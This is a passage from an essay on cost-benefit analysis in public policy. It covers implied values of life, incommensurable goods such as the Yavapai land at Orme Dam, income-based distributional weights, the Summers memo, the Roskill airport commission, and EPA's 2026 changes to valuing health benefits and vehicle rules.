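and is equally consistent with $11 million or $11 billion. Jack Carlson's figures for the Air Force were minimums of this kind, which is why they could differ so widely without contradicting one another. To find a rate of exchange, an economist needs many choices and has to assume that one rate lies behind them all. Suppose the same regulator rejects another rule that would save 100 lives for $400 million. That implies that v is at most $4 million, and no number is both below 4 and above 10. The regulator may have been careless. Or perhaps the first rule protected children from a factory's waste and the second protected mountaineers who knew the risks, and the regulator thought this mattered.

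Kelman accepted that an outsider can work out an implied price after a decision is made, but denied that this price explains the decision. In a cost-benefit analysis, the price comes first and determines the result. An official who deliberates without a price may never learn what price the decision implied.

Some psychologists doubt that people use a common scale even for ordinary choices. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, describe a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62, a score based on how often others cite a researcher's work, and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If the university hires the better teacher, an economist can infer that 3 points of teaching were worth at least 22 points of h-index. Walasek and Brown think such an exchange rate need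 not exist. In their view, people often choose by ranking options on one value at a time, which would explain why their preferences sometimes reverse in experiments. They admit it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, and people could also reverse their preferences because they apply a common scale badly. They also leave open whether goods such as clean air can have a price.

A better argument for explicit prices is about consistency and doesn't depend on what anyone is thinking. Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission, Butters, Calfee and Ippolito, pointed out in their reply to Kelman that regulators who don't balance costs and benefits will probably save lives cheaply in some programmes and expensively in others. Suppose one programme spends $10 million for each death it prevents and another spends $2 million. Moving $100 million from the first to the second would allow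 10 more deaths but prevent 50 others, and it is hard to see how respect for life could justify refusing to move the money.

But this argument compares deaths with deaths, which officials can do by counting. It doesn't show how many deaths, or dollars, a valley is worth. Solow suggested that Kelman read "willingness to pay" as "willingness to sacrifice", since people must give up one good thing to get another. He was right, and every official should know what is given up in a decision. But an official who knows that a county gave up a marsh to get a clinic still doesn't know how much more marsh it would have given up.

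### With one scale or without

If some goods really have no common scale, an agency can either stop using one or use it anyway. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, argues that both cause trouble. The examples come from health care, where agencies often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years. One such unit is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction. Here a treatment can lengthen life, improve its quality for eight years, or both:

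| Treatment | Years of life added | Gain from better quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Weaker version of Q | 7 | 4 | 11 |

An agency that uses the total will choose Q. One that keeps the columns separate can still reject the weaker version of Q, which adds fewer years and has no advantage over Q. But it can't choose between P and Q, because each is better in one column.

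Leaving such choices open can waste money. Suppose one county office must choose between a clinic and the marsh at full price, while another must choose between a similar clinic and the marsh at $1,000 less. If neither project is better, the first office may reasonably restore the marsh and the second may reasonably open the clinic. But if they had chosen the other way round, the county would have had a clinic and a restored marsh for $1,000 less. Herlitz calls this "value leakage". A thousand such pairs would waste $1 million. Open choices also leave room for prejudice, since something other than the official criteria has to settle them.

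With a single scale, the agency avoids the leak but has to invent an answer. Many scales rank paralysis as worse than a headache but differ on how many cases of depression are as bad as one case of paralysis. If there is no correct number, the agency has no reason to prefer one of these scales to another. Better surveys wouldn't give it a reason, because they can only correct errors in measuring a ranking that exists.

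Herlitz finds neither option appealing, but in some settings one seems worse than the other. A central office that sees both of the county's decisions can prevent the waste, which comes from poor coordination. An agency that keeps a single scale could try several acceptable versions of it, as it already does with discount rates, and report which decisions the analysis can't settle because the versions give different results.

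### Commensuration as power

In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998) examine what happens when an institution puts unlike goods on one scale, whereas philosophers ask whether such goods share a scale at all. They define commensuration as the comparison of different things by a common metric and treat it as a form of power.

On their account, commensuration turns a difference of kind into a difference of amount. The burial ground and the road are different sorts of thing until the analysis values the first at $2 million and the second at $3 million. Opponents of the road can then argue that the graves are worth $4 million, and if they persuade the analyst, they will win. If they argue instead that graves can't be valued in money, they can say so at a public meeting, but the total won't change because the analyst has no figure to enter.

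Lohmann adds that analysts often put things on one scale that nobody has experience comparing, and then meet political difficulties they did not foresee. Calling something incommensurable is also political. People may do it because they believe the thing is sacred or because they want a better offer, and outsiders may find it hard to tell these motives apart.

Numbers do not always serve the powerful. The deaths that regulations prevent count for more in Washington because they have a dollar value. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers*, review two decades of research on quantification, including work on how political activists use it, and warn against any single account of its effects. They suggest asking what each measure makes people notice and what it leaves out.

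### Orme Dam

Espeland's main case is Orme Dam, which the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build where the Verde and Salt rivers meet, near Phoenix. Congress authorised it in 1968 as part of a project to bring Colorado River water to central Arizona. The dam would have controlled floods and generated power. Matsui (2011), in *Water-rights Settlements and Reclamation in Central Arizona as a Cross-cultural Experience*, reports that it would also have taken 16,952 acres of the Fort McDowell Reservation, almost 85% of the land, and forced about 279 of its 330 Yavapai members to move.

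Under the procedure Congress set, the government would offer the fair market value of the land, and the community would have six months to accept, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 43 Public Lands*, a summary of the statute. If the community refused, the government could take the land through the courts.

Many supporters of the dam assumed the dispute was over how much money to pay the tribe. In 1965 the tribal chairman told a congressman that the Yavapai were "unalterably opposed" because the dam would destroy their homeland and flood their cemetery. An Arizona politician who backed the project thought that with a cash settlement "they might very well decide they like the dam after all". In September 1976 the tribe voted against the dam by 144 to 57, and Matsui thinks most of the 57 lived off the reservation. In 1980 another chairman, Clinton Pattea, said the land was not a "commodity" and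 was "not ours to sell".

The Yavapai had economic reasons as well. They kept about 800 cattle on the reservation, ran a sand and gravel business and produced about twenty tons of honey a year. One resident, Minnie Williams, told a Senate committee that inflation eats away money while land gains value. An analyst could price all of these losses, but Pattea denied that the present residents had the authority to sell, whatever the price.

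The compensation test has no good way to handle such a refusal. If even one resident would accept no sum at all, the loss has no finite value, no benefit can exceed it, and the dam fails the test. This would give every affected person a veto, so analysts need another way to value the loss. Market value is the most convenient. At, say, $1,000 an acre, the reservation land would have cost about $17 million. But that is the price a buyer would pay for similar land, which the Yavapai did not want.

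Some of the Bureau's younger staff wanted to do better. Espeland's *The Struggle for Water* distinguishes them from older engineers who were committed to the dam and kept repeating its benefits. The younger group believed in rational-choice planning, in which analysts set out several options, estimate the effects of each, and ask how much people care about each effect. The Bureau adopted such a framework for the environmental impact statement that federal law required. Espeland's *Legally Mediated Identity* describes how some Yavapai felt that the framework misrepresented them. When they said that the land was not for sale, planners tended to treat this as the start of a negotiation over price.

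The planners gained a good deal by trying to include the Yavapai. They had to weigh the loss of the reservation against flood control and power, and compare the dam with other ways of getting the same benefits. Bureau engineers had told a congressman as early as 1965 that the larger project could work without Orme Dam. In 1981 the interior secretary, James Watt, chose a plan that left it out. The political scientist Daniel McCool, reviewing Espeland's book, credits both the small tribe and the "number-crunching bureaucrats". An agency that kept to market value, or left out the residents' objections because they had no price, would have found it easier to build the dam.

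The planners' framework could not capture what the refusal meant. It could record that the residents cared about the land very much by giving it a large weight, but a large enough benefit elsewhere could still exceed that weight. If the forecasts of flood damage in Phoenix had been several times higher, the same method might have recommended the dam, although Pattea's reason for refusing would have been no weaker. The Yavapai also faced an awkward choice about whether to take part. Stating how much the land mattered compared with flood control would have meant accepting that some amount of flood control was enough to justify losing it, but if they declined to answer, the analysis might have given their land little weight.

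To treat "not ours to sell" as a refusal, the government would have had to let the community say no, which the planners could not do by choosing better weights. The 1968 law allowed the government to take the land even if the community refused.

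## Whose money and whose losses count

The Yavapai refused to put a price on their land. People who do accept a price for their losses can still object that the price depends on how much money they have. Willingness to pay reflects both how much people want something and how much they can afford, and neither surveys nor house prices separate the two.

Suppose a city needs a new waste incinerator and can build it in either of two districts, each with 1,000 households. The smoke and noise would be the same in both. Households in the richer district have incomes of $100,000 and would each pay $1,000 a year to keep the incinerator away. Households in the poorer district have incomes of $25,000 and would each pay $250. Both groups would give up 1% of their income, but the analyst records a loss of $1 million a year in the richer district and $250,000 in the poorer one, so the analyst recommends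 building in the poorer district.

Adler (2013) points out in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* that an analyst who followed textbook cost-benefit analysis would put hazardous sites in poorer neighbourhoods even if nobody compensated the residents. American agencies partly avoid this by using averages, such as a single value of a statistical life. But an analyst who values smoke and noise from local house prices will still find smaller losses where houses are cheap. If an incinerator built there lowers house prices further, the next analysis may show an even smaller loss.

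### The Summers memo

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo that applied similar reasoning to whole countries. It suggested that the bank encourage more migration of dirty industries to poor countries. The Economist published part of it two months later, to widespread outrage. Summers said he had meant to provoke his colleagues rather than recommend a policy. Lant Pritchett, a younger economist at the bank, later said he had drafted the memo.

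The memo contained three arguments. First, illness and death cost least in lost earnings where wages are lowest. Second, the initial units of pollution do less harm than later ones, so moving some from a dirty city to a clean, empty region reduces the total damage. Third, people want a clean environment more as they get richer. A slightly higher risk of a cancer of old age, for example, matters less in a country where many children die before they are five.

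The first argument measured the value of safety by lost earnings, a method American regulators had already begun to abandon. The second doesn't depend on poverty, since it would also justify sending pollution to an empty part of a rich country. The third is the strongest. Suppose people in a rich country would pay $10 million to get rid of a shipload of toxic waste, and people in a poor country would accept it for $2 million. If the rich country pays $5 million, it gains $5 million and the poor country gains $3 million. Forbidding the trade leaves people in the poor country worse off by their own judgment, and they might have spent the money on clean water that would save more people than the waste would kill.

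This is a serious argument for a trade that the people affected understand and agree to. But the compensation test requires only that the winners could pay the losers, so sending the waste for nothing would also pass, as would paying a minister who keeps the money. The net gain is $8 million in every case. To recommend the unpaid version, an economist needs the further premise that pollution does less harm where people would pay less to avoid it. Critics reject that premise, since people may offer little only because they are poor. *Updating Circular A-4* (McKenney 2023) quotes Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who argue that decisions made strictly by willingness to pay will put most environmental burdens on the countries and people with the fewest resources. Some critics also doubt that very poor people can freely consent even to the paid version.

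The memo's drafter also made the fair point that people could use the moral objections to the memo against nearly every reform the bank proposed to free up trade. Economists who defend such reforms by arguing that the winners gain more than the losers lose rely on the same premise, so a consistent critic has to question it there too.

### Weighting dollars by income

Economists can adjust the total for ability to pay by using distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. They start from the assumption that an extra dollar does less good the more money someone has. If u(y) is the well-being a person gets from an income of y, a common way to write this is

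u′(y) = y⁻ᵉ

Here u′(y) is the extra well-being from one more dollar, and e, like η in Ramsey's discounting formula, sets how quickly it falls as income rises. If e is 1.4, a dollar does 38% as much good for someone with twice the income. Dividing by the value of a dollar to someone on the median income gives the weight:

weight = u′(person's income) ÷ u′(median income) = (median income ÷ person's income)ᵉ

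Suppose the median income is $50,000 and e is 1.4. A policy brings $100 to someone on $25,000 and costs someone on $100,000 $120:

| Person's income | Gain or loss | Weight | Weighted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | +$100 | 2^1.4 = 2.639 | +$263.90 |
| $100,000 | −$120 | 0.5^1.4 = 0.379 | −$45.47 |
| Total | −$20 | | +$218.43 |

The policy fails the ordinary test by $20 and passes the weighted one by about $218. It would pass the weighted test with any value of e above about 0.13, so the exact value hardly matters here. It would matter if the richer person lost $500 instead, because the policy would then pass with e at 1.4 and fail with e at 1.

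The best site for the incinerator depends on the value of e. If e is 1, the two districts' losses are equal. If e is 1.4, the richer district's loss counts as $379,000 and the poorer district's as $660,000, so the analyst would recommend building in the richer district. The weights can be much larger between countries. If incomes are $2,000 in the country that receives the toxic waste, each dollar lost there has a weight of about 91, and its $2 million loss counts as $181 million.

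No one can observe e directly. McKenney reports that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) chose 1.4 because it was the mean of nine studies' estimates. Cordes objects that even if an extra dollar means less to someone as they get richer, it doesn't necessarily mean less to a rich person than to a poor one. Lionel Robbins made the same objection long ago to comparing different people's satisfaction. Most people would probably still agree that $100 matters more to a poor family, but that leaves a wide range of possible values for e.

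### The American option and its critics

OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) first let American agencies use these weights. An agency could make the weighted total its main estimate if it also showed the unweighted one. OMB told agencies not to weight the value of a statistical life, because using one value for everybody already values a poorer person's safety at more than that person would pay for it. Weighting a $10 million value would make it $26.4 million for someone with an income of $25,000 and $3.8 million for someone with an income of $100,000.

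*What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* reports that eight of the nine outside experts who reviewed the draft wanted the ordinary total to remain the main estimate. The ninth, Christina Romer, did not say. Joseph Aldy feared that a weighted total would be a "black box" that could not show whether the poorest tenth of households came out ahead. Scott Farrow noted that the support for 1.4 depended on one very long footnote. But Kenneth Gillingham strongly recommended allowing weights alongside a standard analysis.

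Other economists were harsher. Viscusi reports that all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights in a letter to the White House. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), he predicted that even a centrist Democratic administration would probably have revoked the circular.

Some of the difficulty is practical. An agency can't weight gains and losses until it knows who receives them, and a factory may pass the cost of a filter on to its customers or workers. Hahn and Muller (2023), in *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis*, found that a small number of very poor people can determine the result, and that the result depends heavily on how analysts group the data. Suppose a policy gives $10 each to nine people on $50,000 and one person on $5,000. If the analyst weights each person separately, the $100 counts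 as $341, because the poorest person's weight is about 25. If the analyst uses the group's median income, as OMB suggested, it counts as $100. Hahn and Muller also found that a tighter limit on fine particles could pass the ordinary test and fail the weighted one, so weights do not always favour stricter regulation.

In *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) also examined the problems of data and modelling. The group included John Graham, who ran OIRA when it issued the 2003 circular, and Viscusi. They suggested that agencies work with the National Science Foundation to produce model analyses for different types of regulation. This would address the lack of data, but data cannot settle how much a poor person's dollar should count.

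Agencies had little chance to use weights before the White House (2025) removed the option by ordering the return of the 2003 circular. That version does not mention weights, though it encourages agencies to describe who gains and who loses.

### Weights in Britain

OMB had defended its change by pointing to two decades of British experience. The Treasury's Green Book encouraged weights in its 2003 and 2022 editions, and recommended a value of 1.3 for e. But *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) found weights in only five of 489 British analyses from 2016 to 2020. It left out taxes and public spending programmes, where officials may use weights more often.

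Two of the five analyses covered help with energy bills, two covered the minimum wage and one covered home energy efficiency. In one of the energy bill analyses, officials multiplied gains to the poorest tenth of households by 5.3 and gains to the richest tenth by 0.3. Cecot and colleagues found no analysis of how that scheme's costs fell on different groups.

The minimum wage analyses had a similar fault. Officials weighted the workers' gains but not the employers' costs. In the 2019 analysis, the workers' gains were £922 million after weighting, and the employers' costs were £709 million unweighted. The owners and customers who pay for higher wages may be rich or poor, but leaving the costs unweighted treats them all as if they had average incomes. A government can more easily get the answer it wants if officials may choose which side to weight.

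### Whether to leave redistribution to taxes

The main argument against weights is that governments can help poor people more cheaply in other ways, as Maass's opponents said about dams. With e at 1.4, a rule that brings $1 to someone with an income of $25,000 counts as an improvement even if it imposes a $6 cost on someone with an income of $100,000. If the government could deliver the same dollar through taxes at a cost of $1.33, the rule would waste $4.67. The law professor David Weisbach, whose case McKenney summarises, adds that agencies exist to do specialised jobs such as controlling pollution. Their engineers and toxicologists have no special knowledge of how a country should share its income, and voters didn't choose them to decide it.

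Supporters of weights reply, as critics of the compensation test do, that the cheaper transfer helps only if somebody makes it. Adler also questions what opponents mean when they say weights lead to inefficient policies. They measure inefficiency by adding unweighted dollars, which assumes the method in dispute.

But the $4.67 is a real loss if a cheaper transfer is available, however analysts weight dollars. Whether to use weights therefore depends partly on how likely the legislature is to act, which varies by country and decade. The case for weights is strongest when a policy imposes a large loss on poor people and no one has proposed to compensate them.

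The other main objection is that weights bring the analyst's ethics into the result. OMB answered that every total uses weights, because adding dollars without adjustment gives each dollar a weight of 1. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) presents weights as a correction for a bias against people with lower incomes. OMB is right, but that doesn't make all weights equally suitable. A weight of 1 is easy to check and hard to adjust in favour of a particular rule. Optional weights are easier to abuse, since an agency can choose to use them only when they help its case.

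Banzhaf criticizes two ways of choosing weights. Analysts who derive them from a moral principle impose their own ethics on everyone else. Those who infer them from past decisions, such as tax rates, assume that those decisions were fair, and then approve new policies because they resemble old ones. Two economists each tried one of these methods on American water projects in the 1960s. Robert Haveman based his weights on tax rates, and more of the Army Corps of Engineers' projects passed than without weights. Myrick Freeman chose his own formula, and most of the Bureau of Reclamation's projects still failed.

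### Showing the effects by group

Leaving out weights causes trouble even when an agency uses a single value for everyone's life. Banzhaf imagines four policies and two groups. The rich would pay $8 million per statistical life and the poor $4 million, so the average is $6 million.

| Policy | Deaths prevented (rich, poor) | Cost in $ millions (rich, poor) | Net benefit at the average value | Rich group's gain at its own value | Poor group's gain at its own value |
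|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 200 | 1,700, 0 | +$100 million | −$900 million | +$800 million |
| B | 200, 50 | 1,700, 0 | −$200 million | −$100 million | +$200 million |
| C | 50, 100 | 250, 400 | +$250 million | +$150 million | $0 |
| D | 100, 50 | 600, 100 | +$200 million | +$200 million | +$100 million |

Banzhaf thinks A is clearly better than B, since it prevents 50 more deaths at the same cost. An agency that used each group's own value without weights would choose B. Using the average value would lead it to choose A, but also to choose C over D, although both groups would prefer D. Under C, the poor would pay too much for safety that they value less than the other things they need. An analyst who uses each group's own value and counts a poor person's dollar as more than 1.33 of a rich person's will choose A over B and D over C.

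Banzhaf nevertheless opposes having agencies adopt one official set of weights. He recommends that they show each group's gains and losses, or give totals for a range of weights that includes the ordinary one, and leave the choice to elected officials. Banzhaf (2010) had already urged EPA to report costs and benefits by group. Officials could see from the last two columns of the table, without using weights, that D is better than C for everyone. They could also see that choosing between A and B means deciding whose gains matter more.

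This seems the best use of weights in public analysis, but few agencies have the figures for it. Cecot and colleagues examined 907 American, British and European Union analyses from 2016 to 2020, and only three estimated the net benefit to any part of the population. They found no such estimates in the American analyses from the first two years of the Biden administration, which had made fairness a priority.

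Adler would go further and rank policies with the kind of social welfare function he applied to risks of death. In his example, a policy raises Jim's well-being from 10 to 11 and lowers Sue's from 30 to 25. The policy fails under a utilitarian function because Sue loses more than Jim gains. It passes under a rule called leximin, which counts any gain to the worst-off person for more than any loss to someone better off. Prioritarian functions lie between the two, and a number, γ, sets how much priority they give worse-off people. The policy fails if γ is 1 and passes if γ is 2.

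Income weights can approximate such a function, with e representing how much well-being a dollar brings and γ representing how much that well-being should count. In *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) accept weights based on e but reject weights based on γ. Their approach would keep analysts from having to make the most openly moral judgment, though treating everyone's well-being as equally important is also a moral position.

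### Who has standing

Weights set how much a loss counts, but analysts leave some losses out entirely. In a 1986 article, Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae borrowed the legal term "standing" for the question of whose losses count. The largest sums depend on whether foreigners have standing, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does most of its damage outside the country that emits it.

A government that cares only about its own citizens may still have a reason to count damage abroad. Suppose a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage, shared equally among ten countries, and each country could cut one tonne for $40. A country that counts only its own damage will refuse to spend $40 to save itself $10. But if all ten make the cut, each spends $40 and avoids $100 of damage to itself. OMB used this argument in 2023 when it let agencies include effects on foreigners in their main analysis of some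 rules, though citizens and residents remained the usual focus. The argument works only if other governments respond with cuts of their own, so Aldy wanted agencies to explain how they would use the higher damage figure to persuade those governments.

Viscusi wanted the main figure to be benefits to the United States, because he thinks American policy should reflect Americans' preferences rather than promote welfare worldwide. He supported reporting global benefits as well. Gillingham answered that a simple domestic figure can mislead even about American interests, since it leaves out Americans abroad, indirect effects and the response of other countries. Cordes suggested counting what Americans would pay to protect foreigners, which is probably more than nothing but less than the full damage. All three argued mainly from American interests or preferences. Someone who thinks a country should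 count any harm it does to its neighbours will want the whole $100 included, whether or not anyone reciprocates.

Whichever rule an agency chooses, it should apply the same rule to costs as to benefits. If a regulation costs firms $100 million and foreign shareholders bear $30 million of that, an analyst who ignores foreigners should report a cost of $70 million. OMB told agencies in 2023 to be consistent in this way. The Trump administration's 2025 guidance on greenhouse gases counts only climate damage to the United States, so to be consistent, agencies would have to leave out foreign shareholders' costs too.

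People who are not yet born can't answer surveys or bid for houses, so someone has to judge what they would want. Economists who discount future generations' losses because those generations will be richer are already weighting by income, as Adler notes. If e is 1.4, a dollar lost by descendants who are twice as rich as the median person today counts as 38 cents. By the same reasoning, a dollar lost today by someone half as rich as the median counts as $2.64. Britain's long-standing 3.5% discount rate includes the adjustment for richer descendants, with an e of 1, as Cordes explains. In the regulatory analyses that Cecot and colleagues studied, British officials hardly ever adjusted for income differences among people alive today.

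Animals have no standing in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. OMB defined the services of nature as contributions to human welfare, so a fish counts if people want to eat it, watch it or know that it exists. Economists who asked what households would pay to save birds from waste oil were measuring a loss to the households. If nobody cared about the birds, their deaths would be valued at zero. Utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have objected that suffering matters whoever feels it. Animals have no money, so an analyst who wanted to count their suffering directly would need a measure other than willingness to pay.

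Most analysts also exclude gains from crime. Suppose a thief steals a bicycle that is worth $500 to its owner and $200 to the thief, and a police patrol could prevent each such theft for $400. If only the owner counts, the patrol has a net benefit of $100 per theft prevented. If the thief counts too, each theft destroys only $300 of value, and the patrol has a net loss of $100. Few people would reject the patrol because of the thief's gain, since the thief had no right to the bicycle.

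That answer is harder to apply when the law itself is in question. A government deciding whether to legalise cannabis can't ignore users' enjoyment because the drug is illegal, since the analysis is supposed to help decide whether it should be. The same problem arises in deciding whether to raise a speed limit, because the main benefit is the time drivers save by exceeding the present one.

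## Whether the figures bind officials or hide their choices

Officials can reverse a recommendation without changing any facts by deciding whose losses count or how much a poor person's dollar is worth. Scholars disagree about whether a published analysis exposes such choices or hides them.

### Two predictions

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, has long argued that the figures restrain officials. In his view, people worry about hazards recently in the news and overlook less dramatic ones that kill more people, and interest groups take advantage of this. An official who has to write down how many deaths a rule would prevent, and at what cost, will find it harder to give in to a scare or do someone a favour.

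Eric Posner made a more political argument in a 2001 article, *Controlling Agencies with Cost-Benefit Analysis*. An agency knows far more about its subject than the president does, so it can pursue its own aims and claim that the facts left it no choice. Suppose a president would accept any rule that costs less than $10 million per death prevented, and six of an agency's ten proposals meet that test, but the president can't tell which six. The president may block all ten. If the agency has to publish its estimates in a standard form, the president can approve the six that pass. The requirement helps presidents even if they don't care about economic efficiency, and it may lead to more regulation.

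The opposing view is older. In *Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?* (1972), the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe argued that analysts' techniques only look neutral. He said analysts give most weight to what is easiest to count and judge a policy by its results, ignoring how people reached the decision. Peter Self, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, called the experts who used these techniques "econocrats". Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, and the economist Frank Ackerman added that few citizens can follow a long technical analysis or pay someone to follow it for them.

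If Sunstein and Posner are right, officials will face consequences for a bad analysis and will change their plans when outsiders find the fault. The arguments of Tribe, Self and Heinzerling imply instead that officials will decide first and then choose assumptions that justify the decision, while the public argument passes to specialists. The history of the Army Corps of Engineers fits both accounts. Porter describes how hostile companies forced the Corps to explain its methods, but the Corps could still find new benefits for a Maryland dam within days.

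### The third London airport

In 1967 the British government chose Stansted, in Essex, for a third London airport. It withdrew the plan after strong protests, and in 1968 it appointed a commission under a judge, Eustace Roskill, to compare sites. The government assumed that London would need the airport and asked the commission when.

The commission's research team cut 78 possible sites to four. Three were inland, at Cublington in Buckinghamshire, Thurleigh in Bedfordshire and Nuthampstead in Hertfordshire, and the fourth was Foulness, on the Essex coast. The team tried to price almost everything that differed between them, including construction, flight paths, farmland and passengers' journeys. It valued an hour of a business traveller's time far more highly than a holidaymaker's. For noise, it estimated how far house prices would fall and asked householders how much more than the market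 price they would want to move. Some answered, as the Yavapai did, that no sum would be enough, and the team replaced their answers with a finite figure.

Foulness was estimated to cost roughly £150 million to £200 million more than Cublington, depending on the value placed on time. Nearly all of the difference came from longer journeys. Small delays add up to large sums. If 50 million passengers a year each lose half an hour, and an hour is worth 50p, the loss is £12.5 million a year, or about £118 million over 30 years at a discount rate of 10%.

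The public paid more attention to the valuation of a church. An airport at Cublington would have destroyed the village of Stewkley and its twelfth-century Norman church, which the research team proposed to value at about £51,000, the sum for which it was insured against fire. Self mocked the whole exercise in a 1970 article, *Nonsense on Stilts*. The insurance value was a poor choice, because it is meant to pay for a new building and nobody can build a new Norman church. But it hardly affected the result. Even at a thousand times that value, Cublington would still have beaten Foulness by about £100 million or more. The value of travellers' time, which was much harder to mock, decided the matter.

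The commission recommended Cublington in January 1971. Colin Buchanan, a town planner and the only one of its seven members to dissent, wrote that an airport at any of the inland sites would be "nothing less than an environmental disaster". He also wrote that he had come to fear being trapped in a process he did not fully understand, which was leading him to a conclusion he did not accept. His account supports Self's side, because Buchanan had sat through more than two years of research and hearings, and a villager would have had far less chance of following the argument.

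Yet the econocrats lost when the government chose Foulness in April 1971 on environmental and planning grounds, although it was the most expensive of the four sites by the commission's figures. The figures made the choice clearer, because ministers could see that keeping the airport out of inland Buckinghamshire would cost at least £150 million on the commission's reckoning, but they were still free to decide that this was worth it. The residents of Cublington had also organised well and hired lawyers, which people in a poorer district might not have managed.

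A later government cancelled the Foulness airport in 1974, and London eventually expanded Stansted. The commission had carefully compared four sites for a new airport, but the government had not asked whether to build one at all in the 1970s, which turned out to be the most important question.

### Health benefits without a price

British ministers could see the total they overruled, but in January 2026 EPA removed one of the largest figures from its totals. It had just finished a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas-burning turbines in power stations. These gases help form ozone and fine particles, or soot, which damage the heart and lungs. When EPA proposed a stricter version in 2024, it valued the health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. It prepared no such estimate for the final rule. EPA said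 it would stop putting a money value on reductions in ozone and fine particles but would continue to estimate what its rules cost businesses.

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* quotes EPA's argument that its old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen a long way and the effects of further cuts are less certain. The agency said it would still count the tonnes emitted, and would return to pricing the effects once it trusted its models. A spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday published, that the agency still considered people's health even where it did not put a monetary value on it.

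The complaint about precision has some merit. The Biden administration had said that each dollar spent on its 2024 soot standard could bring as much as $77 in health benefits, and a reader could easily forget the words "as much as". But the usual remedy for false precision is to give a range. Even if the $77 figure were 76 times too high, the benefits would still have exceeded the costs. EPA also kept its forecasts of what firms will spend on filters, though those are uncertain too.

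An invented example shows what happens to the total when the benefit has no price. Suppose EPA is choosing between three limits on soot:

| Limit | Cost to firms | Health benefit | Net benefit | Net benefit with health unpriced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Moderate | $100 million | $400 million | +$300 million | −$100 million |
| Strict | $250 million | $700 million | +$450 million | −$250 million |

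The strict limit is best if the analysis puts a price on health. If it doesn't, having no limit is best, even if doctors discovered that soot kills twice as many people as they had thought, because the last column ranks the limits only by how little they cost.

Officials don't have to follow the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR, in a report carried by GBH, that no court has required the agency to weigh costs and benefits in any particular way. The agency already describes the benefits of some rules on toxic pollutants without pricing them. But Holmstead also thought a sophisticated analysis has to try to price both costs and benefits. Richard Revesz of New York University said that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure. Viscusi, who had helped persuade agencies to price lives in the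 1980s, told the Associated Press that the change would undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation.

Officials could still weigh asthma attacks and early deaths against the costs if they had a forecast of them, as British officials do with effects they can't price. Tonnes of nitrogen oxides are much less useful, because few readers know what a tonne does to people's lungs. EPA's change also isn't what opponents of pricing such as Heinzerling had wanted, since the agency stopped pricing health but went on pricing compliance.

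### Eight answers on vehicle emissions

The largest test came a month later, on 12 February 2026, when EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and repealed every federal limit on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claimed savings of over $1.3 trillion between 2027 and 2055, or more than $2,400 per vehicle. About $1.1 trillion would come from cheaper vehicles, because manufacturers could leave out fuel-saving technology. The other $200 billion was the cost of chargers and related equipment for electric vehicles that people would no longer buy.

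This was a gross figure. The extra fuel and repairs that drivers would pay for appear in the regulatory impact analysis, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). In its baseline scenario the agency used the government's standard forecasts of energy prices and counted fuel over each vehicle's whole life. The repeal would then save $1.29 trillion and cost $1.47 trillion, a net loss of about $180 billion. EPA also tried cheaper oil, and it tried counting only the first 2.5 years of fuel costs. With two discount rates, that made eight results:

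| Scenario | Net result of repeal at 3% | Net result at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −$180 billion | +$89 billion |
| Cheap oil | +$250 billion | +$320 billion |
| 2.5 years of fuel costs | +$790 billion | +$600 billion |
| Cheap oil and 2.5 years of fuel costs | +$920 billion | +$680 billion |

None of the eight is close to $1.3 trillion. The advertised figures also fit the cheap-oil scenarios better than the baseline. The gross saving is $1.34 trillion and the saving per vehicle is $2,420 with cheap oil, compared with $1.29 trillion and $2,330 in the baseline.

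In the baseline, changing only the discount rate reverses the result, as it did for the levee. Here the higher rate favours the repeal because drivers save on the vehicle first and pay for the extra fuel later.

EPA assumed that a barrel of crude oil would cost $47 instead of $91, and justified this by pointing out that the standard forecasts left out President Trump's policies to lower fuel prices. The government's forecasters also publish a high-price case, which EPA didn't use, according to *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, an article by FactCheck.org. Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, reported that oil had reached $106 by April, after the United States went to war with Iran. That is a good reason to test high prices as well as low ones, although one month's price can't refute a forecast that runs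 to 2055.

### Why buyers pay so little for fuel savings

The 2.5-year assumption matters more, and the argument about it is harder. EPA had long assumed that people buying a car will pay extra for only about 2.5 years of fuel savings. In 2024 it used that assumption to predict which cars people would buy, but counted all of the fuel savings as a benefit. In half of its 2026 scenarios, it counted only the first 2.5 years of savings.

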